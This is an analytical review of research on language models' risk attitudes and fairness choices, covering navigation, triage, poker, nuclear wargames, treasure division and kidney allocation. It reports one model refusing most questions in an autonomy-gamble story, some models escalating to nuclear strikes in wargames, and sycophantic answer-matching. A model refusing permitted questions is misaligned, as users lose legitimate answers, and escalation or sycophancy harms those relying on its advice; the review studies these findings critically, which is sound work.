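The navigation score is also an odd measure of caution. The wind pushes the drone along its row, and moving up or down doesn't counter that. Since the start and the goal share a row, vertical moves mainly help the drone get around walls. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of vertical moves to the share of forward moves, with a millionth added to each share to avoid dividing by zero. Over 20 windy steps, a drone that only moves forward scores −13.8. One vertical move raises the score to −2.9, and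 19 raise it to +2.9, so the first vertical move adds almost twice as much as the next 18 together.

A model's choice of triage level partly reflects its medical accuracy. Choosing between levels 3 and 4 requires judging how much care a stable patient will need, which has little to do with risk attitude. The task also penalises missing a serious case more heavily than overreacting to a mild one, so even a risk-neutral model should lean towards the urgent levels.

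In navigation and investment, an algorithm sorted the pooled decisions of all participants into five groups. A score of 5 therefore means that a participant was bold compared with the others in the study, and the boundaries between groups could change if different models or people took part. The scores can rank participants within one task, but they can't show whether a model is more cautious in medicine than in finance, or cautious enough for either.

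### The narrow spread of models

The 100 people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models clustered near the middle. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, which they think averages many people's preferences.

Part of the difference comes from sample size. Six people drawn from a bell curve span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while 100 span about 5, so the six models' range would be about half as wide even if they varied as much as people do. People also had at most 15 minutes per task, which probably made their scores noisier and widened their spread further. The study included no models without alignment training, and its authors accept elsewhere that behaviour alone cannot show why models differ.

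### Stories with stated odds

Researchers can also limit differences in perceived danger by stating the odds. Mikaelson and colleagues did this in eight versions of their token game and 13 short stories, which were about subjects such as medicine, crops and public transport, or about an AI system's own computing power and autonomy. Every gamble had equal chances of a better and a worse outcome. Because the size and spread of the payoffs can affect caution, they first measured each model's choices on gambles described only in numbers, and counted only departures from that baseline as effects of the setting.

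Several newer models shifted little or not at all. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in any setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro became more cautious in only one, where a teachers' pension fund could choose between a certain return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year. Claude Opus 5 became more cautious in nine of the 13 stories, while Llama 4 Maverick tended to become bolder when a story supplied more detail.

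The setting changed earlier models' choices far more often, in 10 settings for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When these models passed up the option with the higher expected value, they had often calculated it correctly but then chose based on the story. Among replies that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The newer models are more consistent across domains largely because they take the domain into account less.

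Even when the odds are stated, a model may consider things they don't cover. Claude Opus 5 chose a certain 6% return over a gamble averaging 7%, explaining that ten years at 2% would probably leave the pension fund short of money. The stated returns do not include that harm. In the autonomy story, it chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review for certain, over a gamble averaging 45, and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. Someone who prefers less autonomy could make the same choice without being risk-averse. The model's explanations may not be the real reasons for its choices, but the score counts both choices as risk aversion either way.

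Some models were also more cautious when the winnings would go to a person rather than to themselves. In the token game, where the gamble was worth 10 tokens on average, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 9.6 tokens when it played for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a person. Claude Opus 5's were 9.1 and 8.0, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 9.5 in both cases. A test in which the model plays for itself can therefore understate how cautious it will be with a user's money.

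Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In the autonomy story, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the certain option came first.

These results are compatible with a stable order in the drone, triage and investment tasks. None of those tasks gives the odds of each outcome, so a model can't calculate two expected values and pick the higher one. Models that choose almost identically when the odds are known may differ when they have to judge the risk themselves.

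### Poker

Poker players also have to judge the odds, because they cannot see their opponents' cards. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em. They measured how often each model chose to put chips into the pot, and how often it raised, before any shared cards appeared.

In 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between 18% and 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. When the six models played one another, four showed no statistically significant change. GPT-5.4, already the most aggressive, entered and raised more often, while Gemini, the most cautious, did both less often, so the two remained at the extremes.

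The models responded differently to higher stakes. Rong and colleagues kept each player's stack at 1,000 chips and raised the big blind, a forced bet that sets the minimum bet for entering a hand, from 10 to 200 in four levels. The share of hands Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fell by about 4.8 percentage points per level. GPT-5.4 cut back more on raising (3.7 points per level) than on entering (2.3 points). Gemini's play barely changed. In another test, most models played more cautiously when only their own stack was smaller.

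The poker study did not collect the models' estimates of how strong their cards were, so it can't separate confidence in the cards from willingness to take risks. Skill also affects how many hands a model enters, since a good player enters more when the opponents fold easily.

Five developers have models in both this study and the one by Sun and colleagues. OpenAI's model was the boldest of the five in both. Anthropic's was the most cautious in all three earlier tasks, but in poker it entered more hands than the models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The studies tested different versions of the models, so this mismatch is only weak evidence against a general risk attitude.

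### Military crises

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was the first detailed study of free-form military advice, and it measured how much the advice varied, not how risky it was. Five models from 2024 or earlier read about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and advised the American president in their own words.

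The researchers compared pairs of advice texts using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their meaning in context. They subtracted the similarity from 1, so that identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. On test texts, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in meaning.

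Each simulation collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs. All five models were well above the cut-off at temperature 1, and OpenAI's models stayed above it even at temperature 0.2.

The detailed results are less dramatic than the abstract's warning that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does. With greedy decoding, prompts that differed only in wording produced about as much inconsistency as repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and for GPT-4 they produced less. For most models, inconsistency reached the level seen at temperatures around 0.6 to 0.8 only when the researchers also changed the crisis, the model's role or the country it was advising, and different crises may well call for different advice.

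The score is also a poor measure of risk attitude, because two plans can differ and be equally cautious. In one pair that scored 0.73, both answers recommended talks with the other side and an appeal to the United Nations, but one proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and the other proposed spending $200 million on automated defences.

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. It also describes foreign-policy tests in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In these tests, models were most aggressive when playing the United States, so a model's apparent risk attitude can depend on the country it represents.

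*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of such dependence. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. They chose actions from verbal descriptions, and Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic strikes and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war.

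For each game, Payne recorded the highest level that a model reached. Claude's median was around 850 whether or not the game had a deadline. GPT-5.2's was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, so it was much less aggressive than Claude without a deadline and slightly more aggressive with one. Because the order of the two models depended on the deadline, a single score for "military risk" would be misleading.

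The deadline may not be the only cause, because each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, there were few games, and a player's moves depend on its opponent's. In both games where GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, a simulated accident raised its chosen action to that level.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's restraint may have come partly from expecting less danger. The models had to forecast their opponent's next move, and in these games GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points. With a deadline, a losing player may have little left to lose by escalating, so the same attitude to risk could lead to a much bolder move. The forecasts could support an analysis like the drone study's, comparing how far models escalate when they expect the same level of aggression.

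None of these studies tested the same models on navigation, medicine, finance and a military crisis using one measure. It is therefore unknown whether the model that is most cautious when investing would also be the most cautious in a military crisis.

### Instructing a model to take a set level of risk

A developer who cannot rely on a model to keep the same risk attitude across domains can specify the level of risk in the prompt. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, using a method that Hu and colleagues had developed for triage scenarios labelled for attributes such as risk aversion. GPT-4 and GPT-5 chose between four insurance plans for three imaginary people with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1, answering 1,000 questions for each person.

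The model answered each question five times as the person concerned and five times as the other two. The first five answers counted as votes for a plan and the other five as votes against. The winning plan matched the labelled choice 89.2% of the time for GPT-4 and 89.5% for GPT-5.

Both models were nearly perfect for the most cautious and the most risk-tolerant person, so given these averages, they must have done much worse for the moderate one. If GPT-5 had been perfect at both extremes, its 89.5% average would imply 68.5% for the moderate person.

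Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without borrowing words from the extremes. The labels could also be the problem, because the original data classed people only as high or low in risk tolerance and a neural network estimated the values in between. The "correct" plan for a moderate person is therefore a guess. Until someone tests models against the choices of people with moderate risk tolerance, an insurer should not assume that a model that represents very cautious clients well also represents moderate ones well.

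## Comparing fairness choices across division problems and patient selection

Unlike risk attitude, fairness has no neutral point, because people disagree about what is fair. A model can divide goods by one principle and choose patients by another without contradicting itself.

Two common principles for dividing goods are proportionality and envy-freeness. Proportionality gives each of *n* people a share they consider worth at least 1/*n* of the total. Envy-freeness means nobody would rather have someone else's share. When there is only one thing to give, such as a kidney, people may instead appeal to an equal chance, to need, or to desert, which takes into account how people have behaved.

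### Proportional shares and envy

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla inherit a painting, a piano and a rug. The table shows what each item is worth to each of them, in points out of 100.

| | Painting | Piano | Rug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Ben | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Carla | 20 | 20 | 60 |

If Ana takes the piano, Ben the painting and Carla the rug, they get 40, 60 and 60 points. Each has more than a third of the total, so the division is proportional. But the division is not envy-free, because Ana would rather have the painting. No envy-free division exists, since Ana and Ben both like the painting best. An envy-free division is always proportional, because if no other share is worth more to Ana than her own, hers is worth at least the average, which is a third.

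Since envy-free divisions often don't exist, economists also use three weaker standards:

- A division is envy-free up to one item if any envy would disappear once a single item was removed from the envied share.
- It is proportional up to one item if each person would reach 1/*n* of the total with one more item.
- It meets the maximin share if each person gets at least what they could guarantee by sorting everything into *n* piles and taking the worst pile.

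These standards can be very weak. If Ana got only the rug, her share would meet all three, even though she values it at a tenth of the total.

### Dividing pirate treasure

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested which of these standards models apply to their own share. In an earlier study, 150 people had each answered ten questions as one of four pirates dividing ten items. Each model answered the same questions in place of each participant, which gave about 1,500 answers per model. In one example, the participant values the whole treasure at $241 and gets a jacket and a rum barrel worth $58 together, slightly less than a quarter of the total. The participant values another pirate's share at $93.

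The participants, and the models in their place, saw one of five versions:

| Version | Other pirates' shares | Other pirates' valuations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Shown | Hidden | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | Shown | Hidden | Keep your share or swap? |
| 4 | Shown | Shown | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | Shown | Shown | Keep your share or swap? |

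The study counted keeping a share as judging it fair. Models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% (DeepSeek-R1) and 67% (Phi-4) of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, matched 61% of the time. No model could score 100%, because people often disagreed about the same question. If three of four people accept a share, no single answer can match more than 75% of them. Models matched the most common human answer on 60% to 82% of questions.

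The next table shows how often people and models accepted shares from divisions that met each standard.

| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | Proportional up to one item | Envy-free up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 12% | 15% | 20% |
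| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

People and models accepted envy-free divisions most often, then proportional ones, then the three weaker kinds, but they differed in how strict they were. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted every envy-free division and almost none of the weaker kinds, while people accepted the weaker kinds nearly half the time. A model this strict, negotiating for someone, could reject deals the person would have taken, and might insist on a standard that no available division meets.

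### Accepting a share and keeping it

The question had a larger effect on people than on any of the models:

| Respondent | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

The two questions ask different things, so this is not a framing effect. Someone can find a share acceptable and still trade it for a better one. GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers to both questions because they rarely accepted a share when a better one was available.

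Han and colleagues also used another language model to label which standard three of the models applied in their written reasoning. When the other shares were hidden, 75% to 100% of responses compared the share with a quarter of the total. When the question was about swapping and the division was not envy-free, 65% to 97% considered only the model's own payoff. A second labelling model agreed on the most common standard in 68 of 75 combinations of model, version and type of division. Neither GPT-5.6 Terra nor Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the three, so the standards that the strictest models applied are less certain.

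One change in the standard looks like a prompt artifact. When the prompt showed the other shares and asked whether the model's own share was acceptable, the most common standard was proportionality. When the prompt also gave the other pirates' valuations, envy-freeness was the most common. But envy depends only on a participant's own valuations, so models had enough information to check for it in both versions. In the published sample prompts, the version with everyone's valuations leaves out the total value of the treasure. A model then has to add four numbers to check whether its share is worth at least a quarter of the total, but only has to compare shares to check for envy. Models may be applying whichever standard is easiest to check.

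Changing "acceptable" to "fair" also made models accept fewer shares, though it had less effect on the most advanced ones.

In the final version of the task, models made swaps that would benefit both sides at least 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Models almost never made a swap that helped the other pirate at their own expense, while people did so in seven of 41 cases (17%). Han and colleagues suggest that these seven swaps may show concern for others, but the number is small and some could have been mistakes. Models differed most on swaps that would benefit only themselves. GPT-5.6 Terra made 99% of these and DeepSeek-R1 made 35%, so DeepSeek-R1 accepts a smaller share partly because it often avoids making the other pirate worse off.

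### Pirates, siblings and refugees

Han and colleagues tested whether the story mattered by giving five of the models eight settings. The pirates became burglars, siblings, competitors, refugees or simply "persons", and the treasure became competition prizes or disaster supplies. In the four versions that showed every share, the models accepted envy-free divisions most often and proportional ones second most often in all 40 combinations of model and setting. This is strong evidence that the order of standards is stable.

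How often models accepted a given kind of division was less stable. These are the acceptance rates for proportional shares when the other shares were hidden:

| Model | Pirates dividing treasure | Siblings dividing prizes | Refugees dividing supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 100% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 88% | 93% |
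| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 32% | 18% |

Phi-4 went from joint first to fourth. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more lenient in the refugee setting, accepting 43% of shares that met only the maximin standard, compared with 7% in the pirate setting. The study concludes that its comparison with people is not an artifact of the setting, and this holds for the order of the standards. But the people answered only the pirate version, so it is unknown whether they would also have become stricter or more lenient about disaster supplies.

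A one-sentence instruction could have an even larger effect. Phi-4's acceptance of proportional divisions fell from 100% to 3% when the prompt described it as a selfish person. When the prompt described Gemini 2.5 Pro as generous, its acceptance of shares that were only proportional up to one item rose from 0% to 37%, and its acceptance of shares worth at least half the total fell from 100% to 37%.

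Han and colleagues report that the personas did not consistently raise or lower acceptance. But a generous person might well accept a small share and object to an overly large one, so the opposite changes in Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance suggest that it followed the instruction. Averaging those changes would underestimate the effect.

### Responsibility and the kidney

The treasure problems leave out need and desert, because every pirate has the same claim. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tests desert with a choice between two patients who both need the one available kidney and are alike except that Patient B smoked, drank heavily, took drugs or ate badly. The study covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. It compared their answers with those from an earlier study of people.

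In the first set of scenarios, the kidney has already gone to Patient A because of B's behaviour. Models rated B's responsibility for that behaviour at 4.43 out of 5 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Models rated B slightly less responsible than people did for the illness (3.76 versus 3.94) and for missing the transplant (3.37 versus 3.56).

In the second set, the respondent decides who gets the kidney. B has stopped the behaviour, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well. People chose A 67.6% of the time and B 3.2% of the time, which leaves about 29% for a random draw. Models chose the random draw 82.6% of the time. They also agreed more strongly than people did that it would be unfair to decide based on B's behaviour (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

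The study concludes that models judge responsibility much as people do but refuse to act on it. However, the near-identical responsibility ratings (4.43 and 4.42) come from the first set of scenarios, while the allocations come from the second. In the second set, models rated B less responsible than people did, both for the behaviour (5.38 versus 5.95 out of 7) and for the illness (3.89 versus 5.17).

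That difference comes mainly from what B knew. The second set included patients who knew the risk, patients who could easily have found out about it and patients who had no way of knowing. Models' average rating of responsibility for the illness fell from 5.07 when B knew to 2.08 when B had no way of knowing. People's average varied by only 0.41 points across the three conditions.

The cases in which B knew the risk are therefore the fairest test. In them, models rated B's responsibility for the behaviour at 6.38, higher than people did, but gave A the kidney only 24% of the time. So the gap between models' judgements and their allocations remains even when B knew the risk.

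Some models also differed from the averages. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose A and never chose randomly. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B in about 20% of cases.

Chat history made models more likely to choose a random draw. Models normally answered every question in one conversation, which covered several scenarios, and they chose the random draw 83% of the time. When each question came in a separate conversation, that share fell to 64%, though the random draw was still the most common choice.

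### "Fault" and "responsible"

The study also concludes that models are much less willing than people to call the missed transplant B's "fault", even when they call B responsible for it. Converting both scales so that the lowest answer is 0 and the highest is 100 makes the averages easier to compare:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for missing the transplant (first set) | 59 | 64 |
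| At fault for missing the transplant (second set) | 32 | 64 |

The scenarios changed along with the word, so the word may matter less than it seems to. Half the patients in the first set had continued the harmful behaviour after their diagnosis, while all those in the second had stopped, and many of them hadn't known about the risk.

A closer comparison uses only patients who had stopped and, in the second set, also knew the risk. Models gave these patients nearly the same score for "responsible" (48) and "fault" (47). People gave patients who had stopped about 54 for "responsible", and their average for "fault" across the whole second set was 64. The models' low average for fault therefore seems to come mainly from low fault scores for patients who didn't know the risk. To isolate the effect of the word, an evaluator would have to use both words in the same scenario with the same scale.

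### Lungs and hips

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* repeated the test in two other areas of medicine, with one case about a smoker and a new lung cancer drug and another about a smoker and a hip replacement. Smoking contributes to kidney disease and lung cancer. It doesn't cause the hip problem, but it makes infections and slow healing after surgery more likely.

| | Kidney | Lung cancer | Hip replacement |
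|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for smoking (out of 5) | 4.49 | 4.53 | 4.34 |
| Responsible for the illness (out of 5) | 3.77 | 3.63 | 1.75 |
| Treatment given to the non-smoker | 16% | 12% | 23% |

Most models chose randomly in all three cases, and the differences in how often they chose the non-smoker were not statistically significant. The models' ratings for the illness fell by about two points for the hip problem, so they clearly responded to the fact that smoking had not caused it.

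Individual models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking always chose randomly for kidneys and lungs, but gave the hip replacement to the non-smoker 85% of the time. Testing it only on kidneys would not have predicted its choices about hips. DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking chose the non-smoker 33% of the time for kidneys and 73% for hips. These models may have been choosing the patient more likely to recover well rather than the more deserving one.

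The lung and hip questions have no human baseline, so the gap between models and people is known only for kidneys. All three cases also involve two patients who differ in one respect. These cases show that the preference for a random draw extends across some medical decisions, but not that it would extend to housing or jobs.

### When models would not toss a coin

Dickerson and colleagues found nearly the opposite in 2025. When they added "flip a coin" as an option for deciding which of two patients gets a kidney, models rarely chose it, although people chose it fairly often. Replacing it with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

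Wording doesn't explain the newer result either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* tested different labels for the random option on five of its models. The models chose "decide randomly" 79% of the time, "leave it to chance" 78% and "flip a coin" 74%. They still chose "decline to choose" 59% of the time, though it doesn't promise an equal chance.

The study's explanation is that the 2025 patients differed in ways many people consider relevant, such as age and number of dependants, while its own patients differed only in culpability. This is plausible, but some of the 2025 pairs differed only in how much the patients drank, and the models consistently gave the kidney to the lighter drinker when they had to choose. The prompts did not state that both patients would do equally well, so the models could have preferred the lighter drinker for medical reasons.

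Some further evidence fits this explanation. When Dickerson and colleagues removed the chat history, Gemini 1.5 Pro always tossed a coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B did so for one. Only Llama 3.3 70B was in both studies, so newer training may also have changed how models respond. Giving the same models both sets of patients, with and without the statement about equal prospects, would show which explanation is right.

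The 2025 study also tested whether small changes to the prompts would change the preferred patient. The figures show how many of the 14 choices changed:

| Model | No chat history | Questions in a new order | Patients' positions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the changes involved patients with different numbers of dependants. Preferences for younger patients and lighter drinkers mostly held when only one of those attributes differed.

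Trade-offs between attributes were less stable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking above age with the chat history, but without it they ranked age above drinking and always chose the younger patient. People in the original study also gave more weight to age, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. A test in which the patients in each pair differ in only one attribute could show stable preferences for youth and sobriety without showing that the model's priorities depend on earlier messages.

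Dickerson and colleagues report that temperature also changed models' choices in two of the 14 cases. The apparent change may be an error in the tables. For most models, the results at temperatures 0 and 2 match but are the opposite of those at temperature 1. Swapping one case's results with the other's at temperatures 0 and 2 removes almost all of the difference.

### Ranking people by need

Hospitals and housing agencies often have to rank many people, and comparing two at a time is a simple way to do it. But a model might put Ms Adams before Mr Brown, Mr Brown before Ms Clark, and Ms Clark before Ms Adams. No ranking can match all three choices, so somebody's place depends on how the software resolves the contradiction.

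Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured such circles with the coefficient of consistency

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*max

where *T* is the number of circular groups of three and *T*max is the largest number possible. With 30 people there are 4,060 groups of three, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. If 5% of the groups (203) are circular, *ζ* is about 0.82. A model that chose at random would make a quarter of them circular and score about 0.09.

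The researchers also compared the final rankings from two runs. The cases came from 1,584 housing assessments in St Louis, divided into single adults, families and young people, and from 500 emergency department visits. The three models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Qwen had the most stable rankings in all four sets of cases, but it also had the most circles in three of them. Llama had the fewest circles in all four. A model can therefore produce much the same ranking every time even though many of its comparisons contradict one another.

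Circles can come from contradictory priorities or from a bias toward the person listed first, because each comparison listed the two people in random order. Asking about every pair in both orders would separate the two causes, as it does for portfolios.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that the proportion of circular groups stayed about the same as the list of people grew. They contrast this with a standard mathematical model in which mistakes occur mainly between people with similar needs, so circular groups become rarer as the list grows. But they made the shorter lists by randomly removing people from the full ones, which leaves the expected proportion of circular groups unchanged, whatever causes them. This result therefore can't show whether the models contradict themselves on clear cases or only on close ones.

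These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may do better. Even a perfect *ζ* would not make a ranking fair, because a model that always put men before women and then ranked each group by need would never produce a circle.

### Triage scenarios with labelled answers

Some developers try to set a model's fairness preference instead of looking for one it already has. Hu and colleagues built their labelled triage scenarios for this purpose. A developer tells the model which attribute to favour and checks whether it picks the matching answer. ALIGN and the health insurance study by Mainali and colleagues adopted this approach in 2025.

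Success on such a test shows that a model can follow an instruction to be fair or cautious, but not how fair or cautious it is without one. The score also depends on how fairness is defined. Hu and colleagues' definition disregards past actions, so a model that scored high on fairness would ignore the smoking in the kidney scenarios, as most models did. Most of the people in the kidney study would score low by that definition, although many of them probably thought they were being fair.

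There are also so few scenarios that a model can get a perfect score by luck. A model that picks the matching answer 61% of the time in the long run has a 5% chance of getting all six fairness scenarios right. A model that picks it 69% of the time has the same chance of getting all eight risk scenarios right.

All of these scenarios are about medical triage, so they can't show whether an attribute carries over to other domains. The insurance study shows that the prompting method works elsewhere, but it used different data and did not test whether a model that was cautious in triage was also cautious about insurance. Testing that would require scenarios from several domains, labelled by the same definitions, and a record of what each model chooses when it isn't told which attribute to favour.

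## Comparing what models say about themselves with what they choose

A developer who wants to know whether a model will gamble could give it a questionnaire. This takes minutes, far less time than watching the model handle hundreds of investments or patients. Developers also write "be risk-averse" into a prompt instead of spelling out a policy for every task. Both shortcuts assume that a model's self-description and its choices come from the same disposition.

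### The card and balloon games

To check that assumption for risk, researchers borrowed two games that psychologists designed for people. In the Columbia Card Task, a player faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each remaining card adds a fixed number of points, while a loss card takes away a larger number and ends the round. Models play a version in which they state in advance how many cards they will turn over.

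In a 32-card deck with one loss card, where a good card gains 10 points and the loss card loses 100, turning the first card gains 6.6 points on average. If the first 20 cards were safe, the 21st gains an average of 0.8 points, because 11 of the 12 remaining cards are good. The 22nd gains nothing on average, and the 23rd loses a point. A risk-neutral player therefore turns 21 or 22 cards, and someone who stops at 10 is risk-averse. With three loss cards in the deck, even the first card loses 0.3 points on average, so turning 10 would be risk-seeking. The number of cards turned is therefore hard to interpret without the odds, and a model that gets the arithmetic wrong can look bold or cautious without being either.

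In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds money to a temporary bank. The player can stop and collect the money, but loses it if the balloon bursts first, and the bursting point is unknown. Models again state the number of pumps in advance.

In the balloon game, how many times a player pumps depends on both their attitude to risk and their beliefs about when the balloon will burst. If a balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump up to the *n*th, the average winnings from *k* pumps are proportional to *k*(1 − *k*/*n*), which is highest at *k* = *n*/2. A risk-neutral player who thinks the balloon will burst by the 20th pump should therefore stop at 10, while one who thinks it will burst by the 60th should stop at 30.

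### Separate sessions and matched questions

A fair comparison needs the questionnaire and the task to be in separate sessions, because a model that can see its questionnaire answers can match them. The questions also need to be about the same kind of behaviour as the task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, varied both conditions with 11 models. They asked each model about its intentions in the card game, such as whether it meant to follow a loss-averse strategy, and also gave it a general personality questionnaire unrelated to cards.

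When the questions and the game were in one session, stated intentions correlated at 0.22 on average with the number of cards a model turned. In separate sessions the correlation was 0.12, although the drop could be due to chance. Personality scores did not predict the number of cards even in a shared session. People's intentions correlate with their behaviour at about 0.47, and their broad personality traits rarely correlate with it above 0.20.

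The study's test of sycophancy, or changing an answer to agree with the user, shows more clearly why the sessions should be separate. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when they were separated, so the earlier answers in the conversation had apparently shaped the later behaviour.

Noise may explain part of the weak result for cards. Stated intentions correlated at only 0.23 between the two kinds of session, and the numbers of cards at 0.41. If these figures reflect how reliable the two measures are, the highest correlation to expect between them is about √(0.23 × 0.41) ≈ 0.31. The observed correlation of 0.12 is still low compared with 0.31, but less weak than it seems when compared with 1.

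Kocielnik and colleagues calculated these correlations within each model, across 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and strategy. The correlations therefore show whether a model's intentions and choices shift together when those settings change, but not whether its self-report matches its choices overall, which a buyer would want to know. A model that always announced caution and always turned eight cards would show no correlation, even though its self-report was accurate. Using 30 different personas instead should produce more variation, but it did not clearly change the correlation for the card game.

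### Giving a model a persona

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used personas to test more directly whether self-report and behaviour share a source. If they do, a persona that changes one should change the other. The paper tested 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B and including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. None of them reasoned before answering.

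With ordinary prompts, none of the six traits the researchers measured significantly predicted how many cards the 12 models turned. Among runs of the four Qwen models, however, higher scores for self-regulation, meaning self-control and persistence towards goals, were associated with turning fewer cards. This matches the pattern in people, who tend to take fewer risks when they have more self-regulation. The researchers then described each model as a character with strong self-regulation.

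Han and colleagues measured the persona's effect by trying to predict from a score whether the model had been given the persona. The table shows the range of odds multipliers across three wordings of the persona. A multiplier of 1 means that the score does not help with the prediction.

| Score | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a persona per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 | Multiplied by 9 to 18 |
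| Cards turned | −0.14 to 0.20 | Multiplied by 0.87 to 1.22 |

The persona was easy to identify from the questionnaire, while none of the three results for cards was statistically significant. The two rows are not perfectly comparable because the questionnaire analysis used all six traits at once, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Two features of the design made a change in card choices less likely. The persona described self-control and did not mention risk. The card prompt also set the model's goal as "to maximize total points", which is close to an instruction to be risk-neutral. A model playing a disciplined character might follow that instruction by turning as many cards as before. The result shows that a general persona is a poor way to control gambling in this game. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the persona were explicitly cautious and the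 goal were left open.

### General principles and particular choices

Self-reports can also be about principles. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models general questions, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and then gave them specific scenarios. Each general question had 11 wordings. The measure of inconsistency is

deviation = |share of scenarios that follow the principle − share of general answers that favour it|

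A model that favours a principle in 90% of its general answers and follows it in 60% of scenarios has a deviation of 0.3. These are the averages for six questions about risk and five about fairness:

| Model | Risk | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 |

GPT-4.1 scored the maximum of 1 on one risk question, meaning it always stated one principle and never followed it. Without that question, its average for risk falls to 0.36.

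The fairness figures are close to what chance would produce. Each fairness question has about 11 general answers and five scenarios. With samples that small, a model that favours a principle 80% of the time in both would still show a difference of 0.17 between the two shares on average.

Some scenarios also measure something other than the principle. In one, a colleague who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses, and the model has to explain the colleague's motive. GPT-4.1 answered that the colleague wanted more money. When the scenario put the model itself in the colleague's place, it answered that performance is hard to measure. Gu and colleagues count this as abandoning pay by contribution, but the question is about motives, not how to divide the bonuses. The kidney scenarios are a better example of models not acting on their judgements, because models held patients responsible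 for their behaviour but then mostly chose at random.

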